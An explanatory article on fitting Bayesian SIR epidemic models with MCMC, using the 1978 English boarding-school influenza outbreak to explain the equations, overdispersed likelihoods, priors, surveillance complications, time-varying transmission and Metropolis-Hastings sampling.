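# Bayesian SIR models fitted by MCMC for epidemic forecasting: how they work, what they cost to set up, and how to report their uncertainty

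## The SIR model, Bayesian inference and what a probabilistic forecast is

An SIR model describes an epidemic mathematically by dividing a population into people who can still catch the disease (susceptible), people who have it and can pass it on (infectious), and people who have had it and are now immune (recovered). Epidemiologists call these groups compartments, and they call any model that tracks how people move between such groups a compartmental model. The idea goes back to a 1927 paper by Kermack and McKendrick.

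The simplest SIR model has two unknown rates, one for transmission and one for recovery. Bayesian inference estimates them from case counts and returns a range of plausible values, each with a probability. These are usually computed with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that produces thousands of plausible parameter sets. Running the model forward from each set gives thousands of possible futures, and their spread is the forecast. *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (Grinsztajn, Semenova and colleagues, 2020) lists some early uses of Bayesian models in the COVID-19 pandemic: judging control measures, measuring the burden of disease and estimating mortality.

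### The school outbreak of 1978

The standard teaching example is much smaller. In January 1978 influenza broke out at a boys' boarding school in the north of England, and an anonymous note in the British Medical Journal of 4 March described it, according to R Documentation's *Boarding school influenza data*, a help page for one of several copies of the data included with the statistical language R. The strain was A/H1N1, which had just returned after about twenty years, and 512 of the 763 boys fell ill.

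The data are 14 daily counts of boys in bed, from 22 January to 4 February. A tutorial on the website of Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, lists the first six as 3, 8, 26, 76, 225 and 298. The number roughly tripled each day for the first few days.

These numbers are approximate. Avilov, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *The 1978 English boarding school influenza outbreak* that the original note showed them only as points on a graph. Later users had to read the values off, and their versions differ slightly. Frost notes in *Influenza in a boarding school in England, 1978* that the first boy to fall ill had a fever from 15 to 18 January, several days before the series begins. Most modellers have also ignored a second series, which counts convalescent boys.

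### The three equations

Let $S$, $I$ and $R$ be the numbers of susceptible, infectious and recovered people at time $t$, and $N$ their total. The model is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\,\frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I .$$

Each left-hand side is the rate at which that group grows or shrinks, in people per day. The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of contacts a person has per day multiplied by the chance that a contact between a susceptible and an infectious person passes on the disease. If a fraction $I/N$ of the population is infectious, a susceptible person's risk of infection is $\beta I/N$ per day. There are $S$ susceptible people, so $\beta SI/N$ people move from the susceptible group to the infectious group each day. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is the rate at which infectious people stop being infectious, so $\gamma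 I$ of them move to the recovered group each day. The average infectious period is $1/\gamma$, so a recovery rate of 0.5 per day means an average of two days.

The basic reproduction number, $R_0$, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. One case transmits at rate $\beta$ for $1/\gamma$ days, which gives

$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}.$$

An outbreak can grow only if $R_0$ is above 1. Because $R_0$ is the transmission rate divided by the recovery rate, a disease that spreads more slowly can have the larger value. *Bayesian Inference in Epidemic Modelling* (Okolie, 2026), a beginner's guide, gives seasonal flu a transmission rate of 0.5 and an infectious period of three days, for an $R_0$ of 1.5. It gives early COVID-19 a transmission rate of 0.25 and an infectious period of ten days, for an $R_0$ of 2.5. Forecasters also need to know the shape of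 the epidemic curve, which differs between diseases that have the same $R_0$ but different rates.

A computer calculates $S$, $I$ and $R$ over time in small steps, because there is no simple formula for them. It starts from known numbers, works out the three speeds, moves everything forward one step, and repeats. For the school, the Stan tutorial starts with one infectious boy and 762 susceptible ones, and its fitted rates average about $\beta = 1.73$ and $\gamma = 0.54$ per day. At the start, new infections run at 1.73 a day per infectious boy and recoveries at 0.54. The difference of 1.19, compounded over a day, multiplies the number infectious by about 3.3, close to the tripling in the counts. Growth stops when infections and recoveries balance, at $S = N\gamma/\beta$, or about 240 boys still susceptible. After that the epidemic shrinks, and some people never catch the disease.

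### People ill now and new cases

The compartment $I$ is a *prevalence*, the number of people infected at a given moment. *Incidence* is the number of new infections over a period, such as a day or a week. The change in prevalence over that period equals incidence minus removals. *A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data* treats this identity as more fundamental than the SIR equations.

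The counts of boys in bed measure prevalence, so a boy who stays in bed for three days appears in three of them. Adding them up as if they were new cases therefore overstates how many boys fell ill. The first six counts alone total 636, more than the 512 boys who were ever ill. Surveillance data usually measure incidence instead. *Contemporary statistical inference for infectious disease models using Stan* (Chatzilena, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2019) describes typical epidemic data as new infections per day or week. A modeller with data of that kind has to compare them with the flow out of the susceptible group, which is $S(t-1) - S(t)$ for a daily count, not with $I(t)$.

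Even prevalence data may miss many of the people who are infectious. Chatzilena and colleagues assume that the boys in bed on a given day are all the infected boys. Avilov and colleagues make a decent case that this is a mistake, because influenza often spreads before the main symptoms develop and a boy in bed is away from most of the boys he could infect. On their reading, the infectious boys were mostly those still walking about, who aren't in the data.

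### What the model assumes

Grinsztajn and colleagues set out the conditions under which the equations hold. The school meets some of them much better than others.

- The population is closed: no births, deaths, arrivals or departures. For two weeks in a boarding school this is nearly true.
- Mixing is homogeneous, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The school had 113 younger boys in a junior house and the rest in ten houses of about 60.
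- The rates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ stay constant, with no change in behaviour and no control measures. Sending sick boys to bed is a control measure, if a crude one.
- The infectious period follows an exponential distribution. A person's chance of recovering in the next hour is then the same on the first day as on the fifth. With an average of two days, 39% of people recover within the first day and 8% are still infectious after five.
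- People become infectious as soon as they catch the disease. The SEIR model drops this assumption by adding an "exposed" group, who are infected but not yet infectious.
- Recovered people stay immune.
- The population is large enough for fractions of a person to do no harm.

Modellers of the school outbreak usually add one more, that every boy was susceptible at the start.

The infectious period in the SIR model is exponential mainly because that keeps the mathematics simple. Real illnesses tend to last close to a typical length; according to R Documentation's *bsflu*, the boys who fell ill spent three to seven days away from class. The difference may not matter much in a large, slow epidemic, because people are at every stage of the illness at once and only the average length shows in the counts. At the school, nearly everyone caught the virus within a few days of each other. Avilov and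 colleagues argue that the counts therefore trace the course of the illness more than the spread of infection. Tverskoi and Rempala (2025), in *Model fit vs. predictive reliability*, also describe the data as reflecting recovery more than transmission.

At the rates given above, the SIR model predicts that about 95% of the school, some 725 boys, would catch influenza, but the real figure was 512. Avilov and colleagues had the same problem with every SIR and SEIR model they fitted that assumed all the boys were susceptible at the start. The school data are therefore good for learning the method, but they are weak evidence that the SIR model describes influenza correctly.

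### Deterministic and stochastic versions

The three equations are deterministic, so the same rates and starting numbers always give the same curve. A stochastic version replaces the flows with probabilities, and two runs from the same inputs can then give different epidemics. *Consistent and fast inference in compartmental models of epidemics* (2022) applies one such version to the school. Each day, a susceptible boy escapes infection with probability $e^{-\beta I/N}$, and an infected boy recovers with probability $1 - e^{-\gamma}$, or about 42% at $\gamma = 0.54$.

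As the population grows, the randomness averages out. *Survival dynamical systems* (KhudaBukhsh, Choi and colleagues, 2019) treats the differential equations as this large-population limit. The deterministic and stochastic models differ substantially when there are few cases. If $R_0$ is 3.2, the deterministic model always predicts a major outbreak, but in the stochastic model a single first case fails to cause one about 31% of the time ($1/R_0$), because the chain of infection dies out early by chance.

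Modelers use the deterministic version mostly because it takes less computation. Fitting requires solving the model many thousands of times. Grinsztajn and colleagues choose the deterministic form for this reason, but recommend stochastic models for small populations and low levels of transmission.

A deterministic SIR model can make estimates look more certain than they are. Chatzilena and colleagues fitted the school data with both a deterministic model and a stochastic one, which lets the expected count drift randomly around the SIR curve. The deterministic fit put $R_0$ between 3.67 and 4.22 with 95% probability, while the stochastic fit put it between 2.80 and 5.79. They judged the deterministic result too precise, and it did miss many of the data points. But some of that false precision came from their assumption about noise in the counts, which allowed little scatter. Grinsztajn and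 colleagues also used the deterministic equations but allowed more scatter, and their range for the same outbreak was 2.7 to 3.9, about twice as wide as the other deterministic range.

### Bayes' rule

Write $\theta$ for the unknown parameters, here $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and perhaps a few more, and $y$ for the observed counts. Bayes' rule is

$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\; p(\theta)}{p(y)} .$$

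The *prior*, $p(\theta)$, is the probability distribution the modeller gives the parameters before using the data. It can be vague (recovery from flu takes days, rather than minutes or years) or draw on earlier studies, such as surveys of how many contacts people have. The *likelihood*, $p(y \mid \theta)$, is the probability of the observed counts for given parameter values. To compute it, a program solves the SIR equations for those values and calculates how probable the observed counts are as noisy measurements of the resulting curve. The *posterior*, $p(\theta \mid y)$, is the distribution of the parameters after combining the prior with the data. The denominator $p(y)$ is the same for every $\theta$ and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

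For example, suppose an outbreak can only be slow or fast, with prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the observed case counts are ten times as probable if it is fast. Multiplying each prior by its relative likelihood gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the slow outbreak and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the fast one. Dividing 2 by the sum, 2.8, gives the fast outbreak a posterior probability of 0.71. It is now 2.5 times as probable as the slow one, rather than ten times, because the prior favoured the slow one.

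With two options the sum is easy to compute. With continuous parameters, $p(y)$ becomes an integral over every possible combination of values, and for the SIR model that integral has no closed form. Trying every combination on a grid works for two parameters, since 100 values of each means solving the equations 10,000 times, but six parameters would need a trillion solutions. MCMC avoids the integral by moving through the parameter space so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each set of values it records is a *draw*. The Stan tutorial keeps 4,000 draws for the school, and almost any question about the parameters can then be answered by counting draws. For example, dividing $\beta$ by $\gamma$ in each draw gives the posterior for $R_0$, and the share of the 4,000 results above 3 is the probability that $R_0$ exceeds 3.

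### From a single curve to a forecast

The older way to fit an epidemic curve is to find the one pair of rates that brings it closest to the counts, for instance by least squares. Extending that curve gives one number for each future day. A matron deciding how many beds to make up for Friday can't tell from that number how far to trust it. This is a serious problem early in an outbreak, because quite different pairs of rates can fit the first few counts about equally well but lead to different peaks.

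A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible counts. In the Bayesian version it averages over the posterior:

$$p(y_{\text{future}} \mid y) = \int p(y_{\text{future}} \mid \theta)\; p(\theta \mid y)\; d\theta .$$

In practice, a program also approximates this integral by simulation. For each draw, it runs the epidemic forward and adds the noise expected in real counts. The results reflect uncertainty about the rates and about the counts that any given rates would produce, but not the possibility that the equations are wrong. If the SIR model predicts that nearly the whole school will fall ill, nearly all of its simulated futures will show the same outcome, however many draws there are.

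The whole method runs in this order:

1. The SIR equations turn a set of parameter values into an epidemic curve.
2. The likelihood measures how probable the observed counts are, given that curve.
3. The prior adds what the modeller knew about the parameters beforehand.
4. MCMC produces draws from the posterior, usually several thousand.
5. Each draw, run forward with noise added, gives one simulated future.
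6. The range that holds, say, the middle 95% of the simulated counts for a given day is the forecast interval for that day.

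## Turning the epidemic equations into a statistical model

The SIR equations give one smooth curve for each set of rates, but real counts scatter around it. The *observation model* describes this scatter by treating the curve's value on each day as the expected count and putting a probability distribution around it. If the curve gives 200 boys in bed on some day, for example, the observation model gives the probability that the actual count is 180. The likelihood is calculated from these probabilities.

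For the school, Grinsztajn and colleagues take the number infectious, $I(t)$, as the expected number of boys in bed on day $t$. The likelihood is then a product of 14 probabilities, one for each daily count:

$$p(y\mid\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{14}p\big(y_t\mid I(t),\phi\big),$$

where $\phi$ controls the amount of scatter. Because the curve itself is deterministic, all the randomness in the data enters at this step. The epidemic models in *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models* have the same arrangement.

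Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the errors on different days are independent. At the school they probably aren't, because an unusually full sickroom on Tuesday will still be fairly full on Wednesday. Cumulative counts violate the assumption much more severely, since each total contains all the earlier ones. *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* shows, with data from the West African Ebola epidemic, that fitting a deterministic model to cumulative cases can bias the estimates and make them look far too certain. Fitting the daily or weekly counts is safer.

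### How much scatter to allow

The simplest distribution for counts is the Poisson, whose variance equals its mean, so the curve alone determines how much the counts scatter around it. *BayesianFitForecast* (Karami, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2024), an R toolbox for fitting such models, also offers a normal distribution with constant variance. This gives an expected count of 3 the same scatter as an expected count of 298, and it allows negative counts.

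Most modellers now use the negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter. If $\mu$ is the expected count, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mu+\frac{\mu^2}{\phi}.$$

The first term is the Poisson variance and the second is the overdispersion, the extra variation that a Poisson distribution doesn't allow. The same distribution arises if each day's count is Poisson, with its expected value multiplied by that day's random factor, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance $1/\phi$. The factor stands for anything that raises or lowers a whole day's count, such as a stricter matron, a weekend or one very infectious person.

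With an expected count of 200 and a $1/\phi$ of 0.12, which is about the value estimated from the school data, the negative binomial variance is 200 + 200² × 0.12 = 5,000. The standard deviation is about 71, compared with 14 under a Poisson distribution. The middle 95% of counts runs from roughly 85 to 360 under the negative binomial and from 172 to 228 under the Poisson. At an expected count of 5, the standard deviations are 2.8 and 2.2, so the choice of distribution hardly matters.

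The meaning of $\phi$ differs between sources. In Stan's *Negative binomial distribution (alternative parameterization)* and in the formula above, a large $\phi$ means little overdispersion. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) writes the variance as $\mu+\phi\mu^2$, so a large $\phi$ means high overdispersion. A modeller who copies a prior from one convention to the other will assume the opposite of what was intended about overdispersion.

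### What the choice does to the estimates

If the counts are overdispersed, a Poisson likelihood makes gaps between the curve and the data far less probable than they should be. Only a narrow range of parameter values then fits well, so the intervals are too narrow. This is part of why Chatzilena and colleagues, who used a Poisson likelihood, got such a precise $R_0$ for the school.

Li, Dushoff and Bolker (2018), in *Fitting mechanistic epidemic models to data*, tested how overdispersion affects the coverage of uncertainty intervals, using simulated epidemics whose true values they knew. They drew 100 sets of parameters from the prior, simulated 15 time steps from each, fitted the models to the first ten and forecast the other five. A 90% interval should contain the truth about 90% of the time. Models with no overdispersion had coverage well below that for every quantity. Models with overdispersion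 only in the observations had about 80% coverage for most parameters, which is tolerable but still too confident. All the models also had some randomness in transmission. A deterministic SIR curve has none, so I would be wary of expecting even 80% coverage from it.

The effect also appears in real data. *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?* compares methods for tracking the reproduction number of COVID-19 in Germany. One common method assumes Poisson counts, and its 95% intervals were so narrow that they were barely visible around the plotted line. Rerunning the method with a negative binomial distribution made the intervals considerably wider.

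Fewer parameters can be identified from noisier counts. *Fractional Order or False Memory* (2026) studies a variant of the SIR model with an extra parameter for how strongly the epidemic's past affects its present course. With Poisson counts, simulated data could identify this parameter once they ran to the peak, when 40% of the population had been infected. With negative binomial counts and a $1/\phi$ of 0.1, slightly less scatter than at the school, even data that covered the peak did not reliably identify it. Fitting such data with a Poisson likelihood wouldn't recover the lost information and would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

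The negative binomial can also make sampling harder. *Inferring the effective reproductive number from deterministic and semi-deterministic compartmental models* reports slight overdispersion in its incidence data, but switching to the negative binomial split the posterior into two peaks, even with a single unknown parameter. The negative binomial is still the sensible default, given the problems that arise without it.

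### Priors for the school

The unknowns in the school model are $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $1/\phi$. Grinsztajn and colleagues give each a *weakly informative* prior, which makes absurd values improbable but otherwise lets the data determine the estimates. In the table, Normal⁺ is a normal distribution cut off at zero, and its two numbers are the mean and standard deviation before the cut.

| Parameter | Prior | What it implies |
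|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate $\beta$ | Normal⁺(2, 1) | About 98% probability of a rate below 4 per day |
| Recovery rate $\gamma$ | Normal⁺(0.4, 0.5) | About 85% probability of an average stay in bed of at least one day, and 6% of more than two weeks |
| Overdispersion $1/\phi$ | Exponential(5) | A mean of 0.2, and 5% probability of a value above 0.6 |

The second row differs from the published version. Grinsztajn and colleagues give the probability that $\gamma$ is at most 1 as 0.9, and explain it as the probability that the average time in bed is less than a day. But the average time is $1/\gamma$, so a $\gamma$ of at most 1 means an average of at least a day. Also, 0.9 is roughly the probability under the normal distribution before it is cut off at zero. After the cut, the probability is 0.85.

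Priors that look reasonable individually can together imply an odd prior for a quantity that depends on them. Since $R_0=\beta/\gamma$, the first two rows also fix a prior for $R_0$. It is very wide, with about 7% of the probability below 1, where no outbreak can grow, and about 18% above 10. It is this wide because the prior for the recovery rate $\gamma$ allows values close to zero, which make $R_0$ enormous.

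The third prior is on $1/\phi$ rather than $\phi$ because a Poisson distribution corresponds to $1/\phi=0$, where the exponential prior has its highest density. The prior therefore favours a near-Poisson model unless the data support more overdispersion. A prior on $\phi$ that looks vague can instead favour heavy overdispersion. The default prior on $\phi$ in brms, a popular R package for regression in Stan, used to do this by strongly favouring small values. Vehtari (2024), in *Default prior for negative-binomial shape parameter*, derived a replacement from the distance between the negative binomial and the Poisson, and brms has adopted it. The replacement approximates a prior whose middle 80% runs from about 0.3 to 100.

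A prior's scale matters more than the type of distribution. The ready-made normal priors in Karami and colleagues' toolbox have a standard deviation of 10, and the team recommends them for cases with substantial prior knowledge. For a recovery rate $\gamma$ that should be between 0 and 1 per day, a normal prior centred on 0.5 with that standard deviation, cut off at zero, has a median of about 7 per day. This corresponds to an average infectious period of three and a half hours, which is implausibly short for influenza. Uniform priors aren't neutral either, since one on $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 puts half its probability on infectious periods of one to two days.

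Bad priors are often harmless if the data are good. Chatzilena and colleagues gave the school's recovery rate a gamma prior with a shape of 0.004 and a rate of 0.002. Its mean is 2 per day, but nearly 90% of its probability lies below 10⁻¹⁰ per day, where effectively nobody ever recovers. They still estimated the rate at 0.48 per day, because 14 counts covering a whole outbreak are enough to outweigh the prior, though five counts from the start of an outbreak might not be.

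### Simulating before fitting

Modellers can find problems like these without any algebra, by running the model on the priors alone. A *prior predictive check* takes four steps:

1. Draw one value of each parameter from its prior.
2. Solve the SIR equations for those values.
3. Draw a count for each day from the negative binomial distribution around the curve.
4. Repeat many times, and compare the simulated epidemics with what is known about the disease and the place.

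Grinsztajn and colleagues simulated 1,000 epidemic curves in this way. They used loose limits of 1 to 10 for $R_0$ and half a day to 30 days for the recovery time. The simulated epidemics were about the right size but extremely varied. In some, influenza quickly reached almost every boy and kept most of them in bed for the full two weeks. Other epidemics started late or died out early.

In a few simulations, more than 763 boys were in bed, although the school had only 763. The SIR curve can't exceed the population, but the negative binomial distribution around it has no upper limit. Grinsztajn and colleagues concluded that this would do no harm here, and the arithmetic supports them. With an expected count of 300 and a $1/\phi$ of 0.12, the standard deviation is 105, so 763 is more than four standard deviations above the expected count. Li and colleagues found that using distributions with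 an upper limit made little difference to their fits, far less than allowing for overdispersion did.

For an outbreak that infects most of a small population, an alternative is to cap reported cases at the number of new infections. *Accelerated inference for stochastic compartmental models with over-dispersed partial observations* (2025) draws a new reporting probability for each period, then uses it to draw a binomial count from the people newly infected. Reported cases can then vary more than a binomial with a fixed reporting probability allows.

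According to Stan's *example of prior predictive checks*, the aim of a check is to make sure that the prior isn't so wide that it draws probability away from feasible values. The check doesn't have to reproduce the data. By that standard, the school priors are only just acceptable. Grinsztajn and colleagues say these priors are probably too wide, but accept them because the data are informative. They recommend tighter priors for a complicated model with sparse data.

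### What surveillance data add

The school is an easy case because someone counted every boy in bed and the total number of boys was known. A health department has only reported cases, and each difference from the school requires an addition to the model.

The first change is to fit incidence, and to allow for infections that never reach the records. The expected count for day $t$ becomes

$$\mu_t=\rho\,\big[S(t-1)-S(t)\big],$$

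where $\rho$ is the reporting rate, the share of new infections that end up as recorded cases. It covers whether infected people get a test as well as whether the test detects the infection. It is easy to choose the wrong quantity in place of the bracket. The manual for Karami and colleagues' toolbox describes $dI/dt$ as the number of new infections per day at one point, but recoveries count against it, and it turns negative after the peak. Their examples mostly avoid the problem with a separate variable that only accumulates reported cases.

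Case counts alone can't determine the reporting rate $\rho$ if the number of susceptible people is also unknown. Doubling every compartment and halving $\rho$ leaves the expected counts unchanged, so an epidemic among 100,000 susceptible people with 10% reporting produces the same expected counts as one among 20,000 with 50%. Li and colleagues estimated the product of the two quantities, which the data do determine, and treated the split between them as a separate parameter. This helps the sampler but adds no information about the split. That information has to come from another source, usually a serological survey, which tests a sample of people for antibodies to estimate how many have been infected.

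The reporting rate also changes over time and differs by age. Bouman, Hauser and colleagues, in *Bayesian workflow for time-varying transmission in stratified compartmental infectious disease transmission models* (2024), combined confirmed COVID-19 cases in the Swiss canton of Geneva in 2020 with two serological surveys. They estimated that the canton detected 12% of infections up to the first survey and 55% between the first and the second. In the first period, they estimated a rate of about 3% for people under 20 and 38% for those over 64. A model with a single constant rate would have missed these large differences.

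Many diseases also need an incubation stage, the exposed group $E$ of the SEIR model, which people leave at rate $\kappa$:

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{SI}{N}-\kappa E,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\kappa E-\gamma I .$$

The expected count is then usually $\rho\kappa E$ per day, assuming that people enter the records when they become infectious. Case counts give little information about $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ separately, so modellers tend to take them from other studies. Bouman and colleagues fixed both, giving an average of 5.2 days from one infection to the next, split equally between the two stages.

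Reports also arrive late. Suppose 100 people fall ill every day, and the health department hears of 40 on the same day, 30 the next day and the rest the day after. On any evening, the counts for the last three days are 100, 70 and 40, so a steady epidemic appears to be shrinking fast. *Model definition and implementation*, the technical description of the R package epinowcast, spreads each day's final total over the possible delays, assigns each delay a probability, and estimates those probabilities together with the totals. Simpler models, including Grinsztajn and colleagues' COVID-19 model, leave the delay out. This is a serious omission for a forecast, because the latest counts matter most and are the least complete.

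Finally, nobody knows how many people were infectious on the first day of the data. At the school the usual assumption is one boy. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, on Ebola in Sierra Leone, instead gives the initial number a uniform prior from 1 to 400. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, and the expected number of reported cases per day is approximately

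$$\rho\,\beta\,I_0\,e^{(\beta-\gamma)t},$$

where $I_0$ is the initial number infectious. The data at that stage fix only a height and a growth rate, that is, $\rho\beta I_0$ and $\beta-\gamma$. Four unknowns go into those two quantities, and the priors have to settle the rest.

### Transmission that changes over time

With a constant $\beta$, the epidemic can shrink only once few enough people remain susceptible. But cases fell in Switzerland in spring 2020 when only about a tenth of Geneva's population had been infected, as Grinsztajn and colleagues note. People had changed their behaviour, partly because of a lockdown. To represent this, modellers replace the constant rate with $\beta(t)=\beta f(t)$ and estimate the function $f$ along with the other parameters.

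The simplest version is a *step change*, with one rate before a certain date and another after it. Karami and colleagues' toolbox has templates for step changes, gradual ramps between two levels and seasonal waves. These need only a few parameters and work well if the modeller knows what happened and when, but they can't represent a change nobody anticipated.

A *random walk* (Bouman and colleagues use its continuous-time name, Brownian motion) lets the rate drift. Each week its logarithm moves up or down by a random amount:

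$$\log f(t+1)=\log f(t)+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim\text{Normal}(0,\sigma^2).$$

The data determine the individual moves and their typical size, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, then without new data there is a 95% probability that transmission in ten weeks will be between about 0.54 and 1.86 times its present level. The prior on $\sigma$ therefore controls how quickly the model can respond. *Sequential Monte Carlo Squared for online inference in stochastic epidemic models* (2025), which includes a fit to COVID-19 in Ireland, uses a prior that lets transmission shift suddenly.

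A *B-spline* builds a smooth curve from short pieces of polynomial, usually cubic, that join at points called knots. The modeller chooses the knots and estimates a handful of coefficients from the data. More knots allow a more flexible curve.

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over whole curves. Usually, the correlation between the curve's values at two times falls smoothly as the times get further apart, and a parameter called the length scale sets how fast it falls. A Gaussian process needs no knots, but it takes a lot of computation, so most software approximates it with a limited number of fixed wave-like functions. EpiNow2, a widely used R package, uses a Gaussian process by default to model a reproduction number that changes over time.

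All three flexible versions can fit almost any series of counts, which is also a weakness because counts can change for reasons other than transmission. If the share of infections that laboratories detect doubles over a fortnight while infections stay level, reported cases double, and a model with a constant reporting rate will attribute the increase to transmission.

### The comparison by Bouman and colleagues

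Until recently, modellers chose among these options mostly by habit. Bouman and colleagues preregistered their methods, then compared the options within a single SEIR model.

To compare distributions for the counts, they used the real weekly cases from Geneva. Besides the Poisson and the negative binomial they tried a *quasi-Poisson* model, in which the variance is a constant multiple of the mean, $\theta\mu$. Poisson scatter was too small for the data and negative binomial scatter too large, while quasi-Poisson scatter fitted well. The following standard deviations, calculated for illustration, show how the three differ when the last two agree at a count of 200:

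| Expected count | Poisson | Quasi-Poisson ($\theta=25$) | Negative binomial ($1/\phi=0.12$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 | 22 | 8 |
| 200 | 14 | 71 | 71 |
| 2,000 | 45 | 224 | 694 |

A large count is about as uncertain in percentage terms as a medium one under the negative binomial, but less uncertain under the quasi-Poisson. Geneva's data were well suited to showing this difference because it had few cases in summer and a severe wave in autumn.

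Quasi-Poisson is only a rule for the variance. *Nonparametric comparison of epidemic time trends* (2020) applies the same rule to COVID-19 counts in several countries without choosing a distribution. Bayesian inference requires a complete distribution, and one option is a negative binomial whose $\phi$ grows with the mean, $\phi=\mu/(\theta-1)$.

Bouman and colleagues compared ways of modelling changes in transmission on a simulated epidemic, where the true answer was known. The simulation covered 100,000 people over 45 weeks, with two waves and two serological surveys, and 30% of infections were detected in the first period and 50% in the second. The random walk, B-splines and approximate Gaussian process all recovered the true course of transmission well. B-splines and the random walk were about equally accurate, and the Gaussian process had a slightly smaller error. B-splines were up to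 four times as fast as the random walk and up to ten times as fast as the Gaussian process, measured by the effective number of independent draws per second. They chose B-splines mainly for this speed. It isn't clear how well the random walk represented uncertainty, because Bouman and colleagues describe its intervals as too wide in one place and as narrower than those of B-splines in another.

I don't think this proves that B-splines are better. There was only one simulated dataset, so small differences in error could be due to chance. The true transmission curve was a cubic spline with a knot every four weeks, which favours B-splines. Some of the fastest B-spline's speed came from being less flexible, since it had a knot only every twelve weeks and therefore far fewer unknowns than a random walk with 45 weekly steps.

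Bouman and colleagues limit the quasi-Poisson result to Geneva's data and say that the ranking of the three methods could change with another disease or a longer period. For anyone using B-splines, they suggest adding knots until the estimated transmission rate stops changing. They measured only how well each method reconstructs the past. For forecasting, they recommend a random walk or a Gaussian process over B-splines, because the uncertainty of the first two grows with time, whereas B-splines can be very inaccurate beyond the last data point.

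## How MCMC draws plausible parameter values

MCMC algorithms use the product of prior and likelihood to decide whether to move from one set of parameter values to another. They differ mainly in how they choose the next set to try.

### Metropolis-Hastings

The simplest widely used algorithm is Metropolis-Hastings, whose first version dates from 1953. Okolie applies it to an SIR model in these steps:

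1. Start from any values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that the prior allows.
2. Propose new values by adding a small random amount to each, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero.
3. Solve the SIR equations for the proposed values, and multiply the prior by the likelihood.
4. Divide the result by the same product for the current values.
5. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the proposed values. If it is less than 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay.
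6. Record the chain's position, even if it stayed, and return to step 2.

With $\theta$ for the current values and $\theta'$ for the proposed ones, the probability of moving is

$$\alpha=\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(y\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')}{p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}\right).$$

The constant $p(y)$ would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and there is no need to compute the integral. This form of the ratio assumes that a proposal from one point to another is as likely as the reverse. If proposals favour one direction, the ratio needs a correction.

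Here is one decision for the school. The chain is at $\beta=1.73$ and $\gamma=0.54$, and the proposal is $\beta=1.80$ and $\gamma=0.50$, with the overdispersion unchanged. Under the priors of Grinsztajn and colleagues, the proposed values have 1.036 times the prior density of the current ones. Suppose that the 14 counts are less probable under the proposal, and that the logarithm of the likelihood falls from −60.0 to −61.2. The likelihood ratio is then $e^{-1.2}=0.301$, and the posterior ratio is 0.301 × 1.036 = 0.31. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it gets 0.25, the chain moves. If it gets 0.80, the chain stays, and the program records 1.73 and 0.54 a second time. (Programs work with logarithms because a likelihood of $e^{-60}$ is about $10^{-26}$, and longer series give numbers too small for a computer to store.)

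### Why the chain settles on the posterior

The example of an outbreak that can only be slow or fast shows why this works. Multiplying prior by likelihood gave 0.8 for slow and 2 for fast. If the chain proposes a switch at every step, it always moves from slow to fast, because the ratio is 2.5, and moves from fast to slow 40% of the time, because the ratio is 0.4.

If 7,000 such chains run at once, with 5,000 at fast and 2,000 at slow, then at the next step 40% of the chains at fast, or 2,000, move to slow, and all 2,000 at slow move to fast. The totals therefore don't change. The share at fast is 5,000/7,000, or 0.71, which matches the posterior probability calculated directly with Bayes' rule.

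The same balance holds between any two points $A$ and $B$ in a continuous posterior. If $q$ is the chance of proposing one from the other, the traffic from $A$ to $B$ is

$$p(A)\,q\,\min\left(1,\frac{p(B)}{p(A)}\right)=q\,\min\big(p(A),p(B)\big),$$

and swapping $A$ and $B$ gives the same number. Once the chains are spread out according to the posterior, they stay that way.

The chains also reach the right proportions from a bad starting point, as long as the proposals can eventually reach every region. If all 7,000 chains begin at slow, the number at slow over the next four steps is 0, 2,800, 1,680 and 2,128, approaching 2,000. The early values still reflect the starting point, so modellers discard this initial period, called *warm-up* or burn-in.

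Okolie tested the method on a simulated epidemic of 1,000 people with $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.1$, observed daily for 60 days. The chain ran for 8,000 iterations, including 2,000 initial warm-up iterations, and gave posterior means of 0.300 for $\beta$ and 0.102 for $\gamma$.

### Step size and correlated parameters

The size of the proposed steps greatly affects how well Metropolis-Hastings works. With tiny steps, the chain accepts nearly all proposals but barely moves. Nearly all huge steps land where the posterior is close to zero, so the chain rejects them and stays put for long stretches. Okolie suggests an acceptance rate of 20% to 40% for two parameters.

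Okolie's own example probably falls far short of that. The proposals have a standard deviation of 0.015, while the posterior standard deviations are 0.002 for $\beta$ and 0.001 for $\gamma$. A rough calculation from these figures gives an acceptance rate of about 2%, or roughly 100 moves in the 6,000 iterations after warm-up. The means were still close to the true values, but 100 moves give only a rough estimate of the ends of a 95% interval.

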